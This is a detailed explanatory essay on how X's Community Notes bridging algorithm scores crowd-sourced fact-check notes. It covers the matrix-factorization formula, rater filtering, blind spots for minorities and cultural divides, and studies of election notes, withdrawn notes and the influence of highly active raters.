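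### What one axis can miss

The line that X's model infers does not have to be political. An expert who advised the Oversight Board noted that if a country's contributors disagreed mainly about memes or a soccer star, the line would capture that disagreement instead. The core model fits all countries at once, and most notes concern the United States, so a division found in only one small country has little influence on the line.

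The second line of disagreement that Andreou and Sirivianos found is direct evidence that one line is too few. To check that it was real, they hid 2 percent of the ratings on X and tried to predict them from the rest. With one line, the typical error was 0.3085 on a scale from 0 to 1. A second line reduced it to 0.2899, and a third reduced it only to 0.2892. When they shuffled the ratings at random, a second line didn't help, so the improvement didn't come just from giving the model more freedom.

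They also checked that the second line did not simply sort notes by topic. They estimated raters' positions from their ratings on eight topics, then used those positions to predict ratings on two others, Covid and Ukraine. The second line reduced the prediction error on those two topics by more than the first did. They had no survey of raters to confirm that this line reflects trust in institutions, and part of it may be cultural. X assigns raters to regional and language groups, which explain 7.1 percent of the variation on the second line and 3.9 percent on the first. Most of the disagreement on either line is therefore among people in the same group.

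The second line matters for which notes readers see. Andreou and Sirivianos looked at notes that had at least 100 ratings and hardly divided left from right. Of these, X had published 71.5 percent of the notes that caused little disagreement on the second line, but only 11.7 percent of those that caused the most. Some of the unpublished notes may have been worse. But with one line, the model cannot distinguish a mediocre note from one liked by people who trust institutions and rejected by people who distrust them.

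The opposite error is more worrying for minorities. Suppose there are 100 raters, half on the left and half on the right, and each side has 45 members of the majority religion and 5 of a minority religion. A note repeats a false story about the minority. On each side, 80 percent of the majority raters and none of the minority raters mark it Helpful, so its overall approval is 72 percent on both sides. A rule based only on left and right would treat this as excellent agreement between opponents, even though all the approval came from one religious group.

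The example is an inference from how the rule works, not a documented case. The Oversight Board raised the same concern in its advice to Meta, warning that groups who disagree about everything else could "bridge" over a shared prejudice. It listed ethnicity, religion, language and caste among the divisions that one axis may overlook. As evidence, it cited a group of South Asian non-governmental organisations that had reported that majority groups dominated X's notes in India. The Board said it was hard to know how far this limited example generalises.

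However, in Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's data, Indian notes containing words such as "Hindu" and "Muslim" were less likely than others to reach Helpful status. The rule apparently leaves many notes about religion undecided, as it does with other divisive topics. But word counts don't show whether the few that did reach that status favoured the majority.

A second axis might not protect the minority in the example either. The rule scores a note by the predicted rating from someone at the zero point of every axis. Suppose the new axis separates the two religions, and zero is the position of the average rater. Nine in ten raters belong to the majority, so the average lies close to them, and the note still scores about 0.72. If zero were halfway between the two groups, the note would score 0.40. A designer who wants the minority's objections to count therefore has to decide how much weight to give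 a small group, as well as how many axes to use. Andreou and Sirivianos found that adding the second axis barely changed the scores of the notes they examined, which is consistent with this.

X says it keeps one axis to avoid overfitting (mistaking noise for a pattern) and expects to add more as its data grow. Some experts told the Board that one axis is acceptable because the system only has to find some areas of agreement, not model a whole society. That defence is reasonable when an error means a missing note, but weaker when it means publishing a falsehood about a group too small to stop it.

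In its *Community Notes PAO Request*, Meta (2025) told the Board it was considering how notes would work in countries where "socio-ethnic divides" matter more than ideology. It also said its algorithm checks whether the raters who approve a note are likely to have different views "on similar topics", which could pick up some divisions that a single general axis misses. But the Board said Meta had given it no information suggesting that Meta's program models disagreement differently from X's.

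### Putting the same note before two countries

There is very little direct evidence on cultural differences in how people rate notes. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti show that people rate notes from other countries, but not whether raters from different countries rate the same note differently. Andreou and Sirivianos compare publication rates between languages, but those rates come from different notes.

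X's public data would allow a rough first test. An auditor could take US notes that people from several countries have rated and adjust for each rater's overall leniency, as in the test for party. If Japanese raters are unusually hard on notes that embarrass Japan, but not on other notes, national loyalty or different background knowledge may be the reason. However, Japanese people who choose to rate American notes in English are hardly typical of Japanese contributors.

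Countries that share a language offer a better test, since the notes don't need translating. Suppose an auditor recruits Argentines, Chileans and Uruguayans to rate notes about a border dispute between Argentina and Chile. Some notes correct false claims that favour Argentina, and others correct false claims that favour Chile. The auditor adds notes about online scams, in which no group has a national stake, to measure how strict each group is in general. The Uruguayans provide a comparison from outside the dispute. If Argentines and Chileans each mark down only the corrections that hurt their own country, the difference is tied to nationality. Asking raters beforehand what they believe about the dispute would help to separate loyalty from what they learned at school.

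Meta's trial in sixteen Spanish-speaking countries could provide such data on a large scale. Meta already restricts its US program to contributors based in the United States, so it can presumably sort accounts by country, which outsiders can't do on X. But those contributors rate only notes on posts created in the US. If Meta applies the same restriction in each new country, no note will be rated in more than one country. To provide the data, Meta would have to show some notes to contributors in several countries and release the individual ratings.

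The trial also needs to test what the axis measures. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti studied only two Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America, Argentina and Mexico, and in both, hostility to elites was a better predictor than left–right position of which side of the axis a note fell on. Meta told the Board that it would test how its algorithm works in each local context before launching there. For that test to be informative, Meta would have to ask some contributors about their politics, religion, ethnicity and first language, and see which of these the inferred viewpoints correlate with.

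## Choosing the rule that combines the ratings

Groups that differ in politics, nationality or trust in institutions sometimes give the same note opposite ratings, and the platform has to combine those ratings into one status. It can count every rating equally, give each group equal weight regardless of size, or use a bridging rule, as X, Meta and TikTok do. The choice matters most when one group is much larger than the other.

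### Majority rule and group-balanced averages

Suppose a pool has 100 raters, 90 from group A and 10 from group B, and all of them rate three notes:

| | Helpful in group A | Helpful in group B | Share of all raters | Average of the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note 1 | 95% | 20% | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| Note 2 | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Note 3 | 20% | 95% | 27.5% | 57.5% |

Birdwatch began with a strict majority rule. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) reports that a note became Helpful if at least 84 percent of its ratings were positive and Not Helpful if at most 29 percent were. Under these cut-offs, note 1 is Helpful and its mirror image, note 3, is Not Helpful. Note 2, which three quarters of each group like, stays undecided.

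If the pool had 90 members of group B and 10 of group A, notes 1 and 3 would swap places without anyone changing their mind. The high cut-off offers little protection, because a note that everyone in group A likes and everyone in group B rejects still gets 90 percent in the original pool.

A group-balanced average removes the effect of group size by computing the share of Helpful ratings in each group and averaging the two shares. This puts note 2 first and ties the other two notes. The platform has to know each rater's group to do this, but X's contributors don't tell it their politics.

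Balancing also makes the result depend heavily on a few people. If one member of group B switches from Not Helpful to Helpful, the average rises by 5 points, while the same switch in group A raises it by about half a point. Suppose the cut-off is 70 percent and each rater, in either group, has a 75 percent chance of rating note 2 Helpful. With only ten raters from group B, the note would miss the cut-off by chance about one time in four.

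An average can also be high when one group rejects a note. If 100 percent of group A and 45 percent of group B find a note helpful, the average is 72.5 percent, even though most of group B voted against it. A designer who wants support from both groups could use the lower of the two percentages instead, but would then publish fewer notes.

### The bridging formula

In early 2022 Twitter replaced the majority rule with a bridging rule. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, who all worked at Twitter, describe how it works. The software predicts every rating with one formula:

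predicted rating = global mean + rater intercept + note intercept + (rater factor × note factor)

The global mean is a baseline that all ratings share. The rater intercept measures leniency, so it is positive for someone who marks most notes Helpful. The two factors are the rater's and the note's positions on the line of disagreement. Their product raises the predicted rating when both are on the same side of zero and lowers it when they are on opposite sides. The note intercept is the approval that remains after accounting for the other terms, and the platform uses it as the note's score.

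The software begins with rough guesses for these values, predicts every rating, and repeatedly adjusts the values to make this total smaller:

sum of (actual rating − predicted rating)² + 0.15 × (sum of squared intercepts) + 0.03 × (sum of squared factors)

The first part measures how far the predictions are from the actual ratings. The other two are penalties, which discourage large values unless the ratings support them. The global mean counts as an intercept, so it also carries the higher penalty. Wojcik and colleagues used a single factor because a second one barely improved predictions on the pilot's small dataset, reducing the typical error from 0.076 to 0.073.

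A note is labelled Helpful if its intercept is at least 0.40, Not Helpful if it is at most −0.08, and Needs More Ratings if it is in between. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the lower cut-off as −0.05, so X may have changed it.

### Scoring the three notes

To apply the formula by hand, put everyone in group A at +1 and everyone in group B at −1, and set all rater intercepts to zero and the global mean to 0.30. Ignore the penalties for now. The note's two values can then match both groups' averages exactly. For note 1:

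0.95 = 0.30 + note intercept + note factor

0.20 = 0.30 + note intercept − note factor

Adding the two lines gives 1.15 = 0.60 + 2 × note intercept, so the intercept is 0.275. The note factor is 0.375, which means the note appeals to group A's side. Note 3 has the same intercept and a factor of −0.375. Note 2 has an intercept of 0.45 and a factor of zero. Only note 2's intercept reaches 0.40, so the platform shows that note and leaves the other two undecided.

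In this simple case, the intercept is the group-balanced average minus the global mean. A cut-off of 0.40 therefore means a balanced average of 70 percent, and the note with 100 percent support in one group and 45 percent in the other would pass with an intercept of 0.425. The formula allows strong support on one side to make up for weak support on the other, although people often describe bridging as requiring both sides to agree.

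Unlike a balanced average, the formula infers the groups from the ratings, corrects for raters' leniency and allows for raters between the two extremes. For instance, if group B's members were strict about every note, their intercepts would partly account for their low ratings of note 1, so those ratings would count less against the note.

The results also depend on the global mean. Truong and colleagues report that X's software estimated a mean of 0.17 from the full data of June 2025. With that mean and everything else unchanged, notes 1 and 3 would score 0.405 and the platform would publish both. But a mean of 0.17 doesn't fit well with rater intercepts of zero. In the same data, 59.6 percent of ratings were Helpful and 3.0 percent Somewhat Helpful, which makes the average rating 0.61. The model's other terms must account for the remaining 0.44, and some of that probably comes from raters'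 leniency. If a typical rater's intercept were 0.13, the mean and the intercept would add up to 0.30 and the scores would be the ones above. The example shows how the rule ranks notes, but we can't use it to predict what X would do with a real note that had these shares.

Real raters are not all at +1 or −1 either. When Andreou and Sirivianos refitted the model, only people with at least 50 ratings formed two distinct camps on the main axis. Most people with fewer ratings were near the middle.

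### How the penalties produce bridging

The penalty on intercepts is five times the penalty on factors, and this difference strongly affects the scores. Suppose five people, all from group A, rate a note Helpful. The note could be good, or it could just suit group A, and the ratings fit both explanations equally well. Because the software penalizes a large factor less than a large intercept, it attributes five sixths of the approval to viewpoint and gives the note an intercept of 0.12, whether there are five such ratings or 500.

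If three of the five raters come from group A and two from group B, the intercept is 0.68. Any factor value that raises the prediction for one group lowers it for the other, so the software can only account for approval from both groups by raising the intercept. Wojcik and colleagues chose the penalties with this in mind because they considered publishing a bad note worse than missing a good one.

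The penalties also pull the scores of notes with few ratings towards zero. In *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) write a note's score as the sum of its adjusted ratings divided by the number of ratings plus the penalty. Each adjusted rating is the original rating minus the global mean, the rater's leniency and the effect of viewpoint. With a penalty of 0.15, a note whose adjusted ratings average 0.41 scores 0.398 after five ratings and 0.409 after a hundred. This direct effect is small, and it changes the outcome only for notes close to the cut-off.

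The effect on raters is more worrying. The software places someone with few ratings close to zero on the line of disagreement, as if they were neutral, and Goyal and colleagues point out that a neutral rater's approval counts for more. In the example, a Helpful rating for note 1 from an established member of group A leaves 0.325 after the adjustments (1 − 0.30 − 0.375). If the same person were new and placed at 0.1 instead of 1, it would leave 0.66. A new partisan could have about twice the influence of an established one. X requires at least ten ratings per rater, but this gives only limited protection.

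### Whose ratings count

X fits the model twice. After the first round, it gives each note a provisional status, checks how well each rater's verdicts match those statuses, and removes raters whose verdicts match poorly. The second round uses only the remaining raters. In the pilot, this filter and a similar one for note writers removed about half of all raters and ratings.

Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores*, a page of X's documentation, defines a rater's score as the share of their early verdicts that matched the note's final status. A rater needs a score of at least 0.66. A verdict counts only if the rater gave it within 48 hours of the note's creation, and generally before the note first got a status, so that nobody can improve their score by copying known results. Verdicts on undecided notes don't count.

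X heavily penalizes raters for approving abuse. Each Helpful rating on a note that raters widely tag as harassment cancels ten correct verdicts. Someone with 14 correct verdicts out of 20 has a score of 0.70 and passes, but one such rating reduces the score to 0.20. For contributors who also write notes, X counts their ratings of other people's notes only if their own notes average a score of at least 0.05 and include roughly five Helpful notes for every Not Helpful one.

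These filters make it harder for careless or malicious people to affect the results. But they judge raters by agreement with the rule's own results, which is a problem when those results are wrong. In the previous section's example, minority raters who correctly rejected false stories about their religion would get lower scores. If this happened often enough, X would remove them from the second round, leaving even fewer raters to reject the next false story. This, too, is an inference from the rules, not a documented case.

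People may also rate differently when they are rewarded for agreement. In September 2022, Twitter introduced Rating Impact, a score that rises when a contributor's ratings match a note's eventual status and falls when they don't. New contributors need a minimum score before they can write notes. Alimohammadi and colleagues reconstructed raters' positions week by week and compared the months before and after the change. The share of raters on the smaller side of the line fell from 41.6 to 36.2 percent. Among 1,202 people who were active in both periods, the correlation between viewpoint and ratings fell from 0.79 to 0.53. Among raters on the smaller side, the share of ratings given to controversial notes also fell by 7.5 percentage points relative to everyone else's.

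Alimohammadi and colleagues interpret this as conformity, meaning that people in the minority started voting for the result they expected. That would fit the incentives, but other things changed at the same time. Wojcik and colleagues report that Twitter began showing notes to all its US users in early October 2022, almost exactly when the comparison divides the data. The model's errors in predicting the following week's ratings also rose by 76 percent, so part of the weaker correlation could come from poorer estimates of people's positions.

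Both research groups propose weighting raters by something other than agreement with a note's final status. Alimohammadi and colleagues give more weight to people whose ratings are predictable once the model accounts for their leniency and viewpoint, so someone who consistently dissents would keep their influence. In a test on X's data, this reduced the average error in predicting the next week's ratings by 5.7 percent.

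Goyal and colleagues argue that consistent raters aren't necessarily reliable. A partisan who always votes the party line is predictable, so a rule that rewards consistency would give that person's ratings more weight, even though they contain no information about quality. The researchers' method estimates how strongly each person's ratings follow a note's quality after removing the effect of viewpoint, and gives less weight to people whose ratings don't follow it. On 45 million ratings from the six months before the 2024 US election, it needed 26 to 40 percent fewer ratings than X's basic model to reach the same accuracy on heavily rated notes.

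"Accuracy" here means closeness to the score a note eventually gets from many ratings, because no independent measure of quality was available. Because the method learns what quality is from the raters, a group that disagrees with the rest for a reason the single axis doesn't capture could still lose weight, even when it is right. The objection to Alimohammadi and colleagues' proposal seems sound to me, but neither method has been shown to select more accurate notes.

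Weighting matters even more because a small share of raters gives most of the ratings. Andreou and Sirivianos found that the most active 1 percent of raters gave 23.1 percent of all ratings, and the top 10 percent gave 61.5 percent. Their votes strongly influence where the line of disagreement lies, and so what counts as agreement across it.

### Checks that X has added

X now runs several versions of the model on different parts of the data. The Core model covers regions where the program is well established, and the Expansion model adds newer ones. Topic models use only the ratings of notes on one subject. Community Notes (2025) explains that the topic models skip the filter on raters because it would leave them with too little data. A rater excluded from the Core model can therefore still affect a note through a topic model. According to Andreou and Sirivianos, X also requires a minimum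 surplus of Helpful ratings and a note factor between −0.5 and 0.5. In the example above, the note with five Helpful ratings from group A alone has a factor of 0.58, so it would also fail the factor requirement.

One rule that X added in February 2025 uses a group-balanced average. X divides raters by which side of zero they are on and averages each side's helpfulness ratings for the note. The note becomes Not Helpful if each side has at least three raters, neither side's average exceeds 0.4, and the mean of the two averages is at most 0.3. Suppose 35 percent of group A and 20 percent of group B like a note. In the simple version of the formula, its intercept would be −0.025, which is above the cut-off of −0.08, so it would stay undecided. The new rule makes it Not Helpful because its balanced average is 0.275.

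Another check uses the "Incorrect" box, which raters can tick as a reason for rejecting a note. The software estimates how likely each rater is to tick it. If many raters who weren't expected to tick it do so, X raises the threshold for Helpful status and can block the note altogether. This gives extra weight to people who object to a note from their own side. It could also help catch notes that are popular but wrong, as long as some of the people likely to support them notice the mistake.

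In March 2025, X also began waiting 30 minutes before showing any Community Note that qualifies as Helpful, during which contributors can continue to rate it. A separate model predicts whether the note will later lose its status, using among other things the number of Helpful and Not Helpful ratings from each side and from the middle. It can extend the delay to as much as three hours. The extra ratings should make the result less dependent on who happened to vote first. The delay seems acceptable, given that notes already take 26 hours on average to appear, but speed does matter. Alimohammadi and colleagues cite research in which notes reduced reposts by about half when they appeared within 12 hours, and by less than 10 percent after about 48 hours.

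Despite the many additions, the original formula still accounts for most of what X decides. Andreou and Sirivianos fitted only the basic model with one factor and compared the note intercepts with X's decisions. In a random pair of one published and one rejected note, the published note would have the higher intercept 99.3 percent of the time. Outsiders can also run the full published code. *Request a Note* (2025) reports that its reproduction gave 99.7 percent of notes the same status as X did. Because most notes are undecided, even a crude copy would often match X, but it would be unlikely to match this often.

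### Does bridging select better notes?

The main evidence for the bridging rule comes from Twitter itself. Wojcik and colleagues surveyed Twitter users who did not take part in Birdwatch, so the people judging the notes were not the ones whose ratings had selected them. The researchers randomly showed some users only a misleading tweet and others the tweet with a note, then asked both groups whether they agreed with the tweet's main claim. A third group saw the note and said whether it was helpful.

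In December 2021 the survey compared notes that passed the 84 percent majority rule with notes that scored highly under the new formula. People who saw a note from the majority rule were 22 percent less likely to agree with the tweet than people who saw no note. For notes chosen by the formula, the figure was 41 percent. The table shows how many respondents found the notes at least somewhat helpful, with margins of error:

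| | Notes chosen by majority rule | Notes chosen by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 71.3% (±3.5) | 75.0% (±5.7) |
| Independents | 41.4% (±4.8) | 51.5% (±9.1) |
| Republicans | 35.4% (±6.4) | 47.0% (±12.4) |

The gap between the parties narrows from 36 points to 28, mainly because Republicans liked the formula's notes more. A bridging rule should have this effect, but the margins of error for Republicans overlap, and the comparison used only 38 notes.

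The comparison also mixes two differences between the rules, how they combine ratings and how selective they are. Notes that passed the majority rule account for 89 percent of the responses about agreement with the tweet, and notes that the formula chose account for only 24 percent (some notes passed both), so the formula was much more selective. A majority rule that kept only its best quarter of notes might also have done better than the one Twitter tested, but the published comparison doesn't include one. The team considered other rules, including a weighted average and a score for cross-party support, and says that the formula performed best overall, but the paper's tables don't give separate results for those rules. We therefore don't know whether bridging is better than a simple group-balanced average, or by how much.

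A larger survey in April 2022 tested 46 notes that the new formula had scored highly. People who saw them were 26 percent less likely to agree with the misleading tweet, and the effect did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans. The notes also made people in both parties more likely to agree with the note's own claim, but this effect was about twice as large for Democrats on the log-odds scale (1.44 against 0.74). A rule that rewards agreement among contributors evidently does not guarantee equal appeal among the public, since about 78 percent of Democrats and 48 percent of Republicans found these notes helpful.

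For ethical reasons, the team removed three notes with factual errors from each survey. That was reasonable, but the results therefore don't measure how often the formula approves a false note. Twitter also ran an experiment on its live platform, in which people who saw notes were 25 to 34 percent less likely to like or retweet the post. The experiment compared showing notes with showing none, so it is stronger evidence for having notes than for any particular rule for choosing them.

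### Did the new rule change the raters?

The change could also lead people to rate in a less partisan way, once they knew that one-sided support no longer counted. Twitter told contributors about it in a banner on the rating page. Bertani and colleagues compared the eight months before the change with the seven months after, using 8,805 English-language notes and their ratings.

They drew a network for each period, with a positive tie where one contributor mostly approved of another's notes and a negative tie where the contributor mostly rejected them. They then looked for the division into two camps that best kept positive ties within camps and negative ties between them. Even in the best division, some ties break this pattern. Alignment measures how many fewer do so than in a network with the same ties but randomly shuffled signs. A value of 1 would mean two perfectly opposed camps, and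 0 would mean no more structure than chance.

Alignment fell from 0.740 to 0.649 after the change, so contributors were less clearly divided into two sides. The share of negative ties rose from 32 to 39 percent, which means people rejected each other's notes more often, but those rejections followed the earlier division less consistently. Newcomers don't seem to explain this. When the researchers limited the later network to people who had also been active before the change, alignment was even lower, at 0.620, and the share of negative ties was higher, at 44.6 percent.

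Bertani and colleagues suggest that contributors may have rejected more notes because a Not Helpful rating is an easy way to build up Rating Impact. This is unlikely to be the main reason, because Alimohammadi and colleagues date Rating Impact to September 2022, the last month of the study. The study also has no comparison group that kept the old rule. Between the two periods, the number of raters doubled and the topics in the news changed.

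Even if the new rule caused the fall in alignment, the fall may not be an improvement. People might have begun to judge notes on their merits or to guess which would win, and either change would make the two camps less distinct. Alimohammadi and colleagues report a similar weakening of viewpoint later in the same year and regard it as a loss of honest dissent. To tell the two explanations apart, we would need to know whether ratings came closer to an independent judgement of the notes.

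Bertani and colleagues collected such judgements for a different purpose. They took 80 random notes from each period and asked ten people recruited online to rate each one. On average, about 58 percent found a note from the earlier period helpful, compared with 64 percent for the later period. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.155), and a study would need roughly 270 notes from each period to detect one of this size reliably. The sample also included notes regardless of their status, so it tests whether contributors wrote better notes after the change, not whether the bridging rule chose better ones to publish.

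Testing the rules directly would take fairly little effort, because anyone can use X's data to apply all of them to the same ratings. An auditor could set the cut-offs so that the same number of notes pass under a majority rule, a group-balanced average and the bridging rule, making the rules equally strict. Many notes would pass under all three and need no further study. Fact-checkers and a politically mixed panel could then judge only the notes that pass under some rules but not others, without knowing which rules each note passed.

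## Checking what the bridging rule leaves undecided

Notes that would pass under a majority rule but fail under the bridging rule mostly stay undecided, so readers never see them. This makes partisan rating harder to notice than under a majority rule, where the larger side's bias affects which notes the platform publishes. With bridging, bias on either side mostly keeps notes from being published. If the forty sceptics rejected the accurate ballot note only because it embarrassed an ally, readers would see a post without a note, as if nobody had tried to correct it.

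Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 85.2 percent of the notes on X that called a post misleading stayed undecided, while 12.0 percent reached Helpful status and 2.8 percent became Not Helpful. An auditor who looks only at published notes therefore examines about one in eight.

### Sorting the undecided notes

A note can stay undecided because few people rated it, because its raters were split, or because everyone found it mediocre. The score alone doesn't separate a split note from a mediocre one. In the previous section's simplified formula, a mediocre note that half of each group likes has an intercept of 0.20, and the ballot note, with its split support, has one of 0.275, so both fall between the cut-offs. The note factor does separate them, because it is zero for the mediocre note and 0.375 for the split one. Anyone can estimate it from X's data.

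The data do not show why the raters split, since the reasons they tick may not be their real ones. An auditor first needs to know how many of the split notes were accurate. Fact-checkers could judge a random sample of about 385 notes without seeing the ratings, which would be enough to estimate the accurate share to within five percentage points. The auditor could then check which group had voted against the accurate notes. The sample has to come from X's original files, because training datasets such as Xing and colleagues' leave out undecided notes.

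### Election notes and scam notes

Nobody has published such an audit for a whole platform, but publication rates by topic give some indication of where notes get stuck. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti used keywords to find notes about four elections. They compared the share that reached Helpful status with the share for all notes from the same period, which ran from a month before each election to a week after it:

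| Election | Notes about the election | All notes in the period |
|---|---|---|
| United States, presidential, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| United Kingdom, general, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| France, legislative, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
| Germany, federal, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

Election notes in the United States were less than half as likely to reach Helpful status as notes in general. In the other three countries they were about three quarters as likely. The right-hand column includes election notes, so the gap between them and other notes is somewhat larger than the table shows. By comparison, 39 percent of notes about scams, frauds and impersonation reached Helpful status.

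Bouchaud and Ramaciotti conclude that the rule under-moderates polarising content by design. The figures fit that conclusion, but they don't show that accurate election notes fail more often than accurate notes on other subjects. Elections attract opinions and predictions, which are harder to check than a fake investment offer. Poynter (2024) described many notes on posts about the US election as "banal bickering". If election notes are worse on average, any good rule would publish fewer of them.

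Fortune (2024) reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that tracks online speech, did check notes for accuracy in a study of the same election. Of the 283 misleading election posts on X that it examined, 209 (74 percent) had accurate notes that X did not display. The center has an interest in the result, since Engadget's *X’s Community Notes feature has one job* calls it one of X's most vocal opponents and X has sued it. It also selected the posts and judged the notes itself. Even so, a count like this is better evidence than a publication rate that accurate corrections are not being displayed.

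### The Los Angeles vote rumour

A case from June 2026 closely resembles the ballot example. After the Los Angeles mayoral primary on 2 June, posts on X claimed that a late update had added 24,000 votes, none of them for Spencer Pratt, the conservative challenger. In *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, DiResta (2026) traced the rumour to the Associated Press's automated feed. The feed added the votes for one group of candidates sixty seconds before those for the group that included Pratt, and someone took a screenshot in between. Over the two updates, Pratt gained 21,870 votes, more than either main rival. County records confirmed this, and the Trump administration's federal prosecutor in Los Angeles called the claim false.

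DiResta found 60 notes on 29 posts with about 25 million views in total. Fifty-one of the notes debunked the claim and eight defended it. None reached Helpful status. The notes had plenty of ratings, and NoteTracker, a dashboard that separates notes with too few ratings from deadlocked ones, classified nearly all of them as deadlocked.

That rules out a shortage of ratings as the main cause. DiResta's explanation is that people with a partisan reason to believe the rumour in effect had a veto. This is plausible, but the analysis doesn't include which raters voted against the notes or what reasons they ticked. Some may have rejected a note because the same post already had several others. The partisan explanation would be much stronger if X's data showed that most of the opposition to all 51 notes came from one side of the line of disagreement, whatever the notes' wording and sources. The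 case also attracted attention because the system failed, so it can't be used to estimate how often such failures happen.

### NewsGuard's count before the midterms

In October 2026 NewsGuard, a company that rates the credibility of news sites, reported that Community Notes had failed to flag 93.1 percent of false claims on X about the US midterm elections. According to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026), only 13 of the posts that NewsGuard identified carried notes. Elon Musk, X's owner, had posted at least four false claims, and none of those posts carried a note. If the 13 posts are the remaining 6.9 percent, NewsGuard examined about 188.

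IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims* (2026) makes clear that the percentage refers to posts. The posts spread 27 claims, and for 23 of them no post was flagged, so the 13 notes apparently dealt with only the other four.

NewsGuard chose the claims itself. EconoTimes' *X Accounted for 55% of Tracked Midterm False-Claim Appearances, NewsGuard Says* (2026) reports that the company's election tracker had listed 27 false claims by 19 October, which had appeared 382 times on 12 platforms. The matching number suggests that the count used this list. NewsGuard's wider database of false claims draws on more than 35,000 monitored sources, according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *False Claim Fingerprints* (2026), and the company may have compiled the election list in the same way. EconoTimes notes that the report by the news agency AFP, which made the count widely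 known, gave no sample size, dates or method, so we don't know how NewsGuard picked the posts for each claim.

A list of viral and provably false claims is a reasonable test of coverage, because a correction system should catch those first. But it doesn't test the bridging rule separately from the earlier steps, because some of the posts may never have had a proposed note to rate. In Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's data, contributors proposed a note for only 12.5 percent of the posts for which users had requested one. To find out how much of the 93.1 percent is due to the rule, NewsGuard would have to report how many of the unflagged posts had an accurate proposed note.

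The two 6.9 percent figures also match only by coincidence. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's is the share of proposed notes about the 2024 election that X published, and NewsGuard's is the share of false posts in 2026 that carried a published note.

### How many good notes get lost when everyone is honest

Truong and colleagues used simulations to test whether X's software would fail to publish helpful notes even if nobody tried to cheat. They gave each simulated note a true intercept and factor, and each simulated rater a true leniency and viewpoint. They generated ratings from these values, then ran X's published code on the ratings to see which notes it would publish. They counted a note as helpful if its true intercept and factor met X's cut-offs. In the runs described here, all raters were honest, so none deliberately voted down helpful notes.

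When 2,000 raters each rated all 2,000 notes, the code left 1.3 percent of the helpful notes unpublished, and 7.0 percent of the notes it published were unhelpful.

People on a real platform rate only a tiny fraction of the notes, so the main simulations spread about 1.84 million ratings across 10,750 raters and 20,000 notes, as unevenly as on X. The average rater had rated fewer than one note in a hundred. Here the code consistently left more than 40 percent of helpful notes unpublished. The missing ratings may not explain the whole change, because the notes' true helpfulness also varied more in this set-up than in the other. That difference should, if anything, have made helpful notes easier to recognise, since it puts fewer of them close to the cut-off.

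Truong and colleagues then varied one feature at a time:

- When raters differed greatly in leniency, more than 80 percent of helpful notes went unpublished. With few ratings per person, the software has trouble telling a good note from one that happened to get generous raters.
- When the notes themselves were highly polarised, almost 80 percent of the published notes were unhelpful. This result partly follows from the definition. If most notes are too one-sided to count as helpful, even a few mistakes can make up a large share of what the code publishes.
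- When people mostly rated notes that leaned their own way, both errors increased. The software then sees little evidence of how the other side would judge a note.
- When people mostly rated notes that leaned the other way, both errors decreased, although many helpful notes still went unpublished.

The last two results suggest a practical remedy. A platform could show each contributor more notes that people with the opposite viewpoint tend to like, without changing the formula.

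To produce these percentages, the researchers chose the true values themselves and generated ratings with the same kind of formula that X uses to interpret them. The simulation therefore tests whether the software can recover those values from incomplete ratings. It doesn't test whether notes with high intercepts are more likely to be accurate, and real raters may disagree in ways that the formula leaves out. For these reasons, the percentages don't estimate how many accurate notes X withholds.

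The definition of a helpful note matters even more for the ballot example. A note whose true intercept is 0.275 counts as unhelpful in the simulation, however accurate it is, so the researchers would score the code as correct for withholding it. The 40 percent includes only notes that the rule is supposed to publish but misses, so accurate notes that one group rejects would be additional. Truong and colleagues also found that a small minority of raters can deliberately keep helpful notes from appearing.

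### Notes that appear and then vanish

Some notes reach Helpful status and then lose it. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026), in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, followed 437,396 notes from November 2022 to July 2024. X displayed 43,782 of them and later withdrew 30.2 percent of those (13,202). Notes on political posts had about 18 percent higher odds of being withdrawn than notes on other posts, and notes on science posts had about 31 percent lower odds.

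Displaying a note changes who rates it. In the four hours after a note appeared, the number of ratings rose by 17 percent for notes that stayed up and by 90 percent for notes that later disappeared. Most of the new ratings were favourable, even for the notes that disappeared. People whose past ratings were unlike the note writer's gave only 7.9 percent of the ratings in the hours around display, but they became more negative, especially towards the notes that later disappeared.

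Chuai and colleagues reran X's algorithm without these dissimilar raters to measure their influence. Scores rose most for the notes that had disappeared. They conclude that polarised rating plays a substantial part in notes disappearing. They also found that dissimilar raters turned against notes citing high-quality sources, which suggests these raters weren't just removing badly sourced notes.

The rerun provides only limited evidence. Removing people who mostly voted against a note will usually raise its score, even if they had good reasons. The paper reports changes in scores, so we don't know how many notes would have stayed up. Fact-checkers also didn't judge the notes that vanished. Some notes may have vanished by chance, because a note that has just passed the cut-off may have been lucky with its early raters. The data also predate X's delay before displaying notes, which should prevent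 some of these reversals.

### The influence of the most active raters

The result can also depend on whether a few very active people take part. In *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*, Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026) used X's public record up to December 2025, with about 184 million ratings from 1.3 million people. A fifth of the raters gave about 80 percent of the ratings. These raters also returned to the same targets, rating notes on posts by fewer different authors than they would have by picking notes at random.

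The researchers estimated raters' political leaning from their ratings of notes on posts by accounts with a known or inferred party. Approving a note that calls a Republican's post misleading counts as a Democratic signal, and rejecting it counts as a Republican one. For Democrats' posts, the signals are reversed. Each rater's score is the number of Republican signals minus the number of Democratic ones, divided by the total, so it runs from −1 to 1. The median rater scored −0.11, which is slightly Democratic. The most active tenth of raters were the most polarised and leaned clearly Republican.

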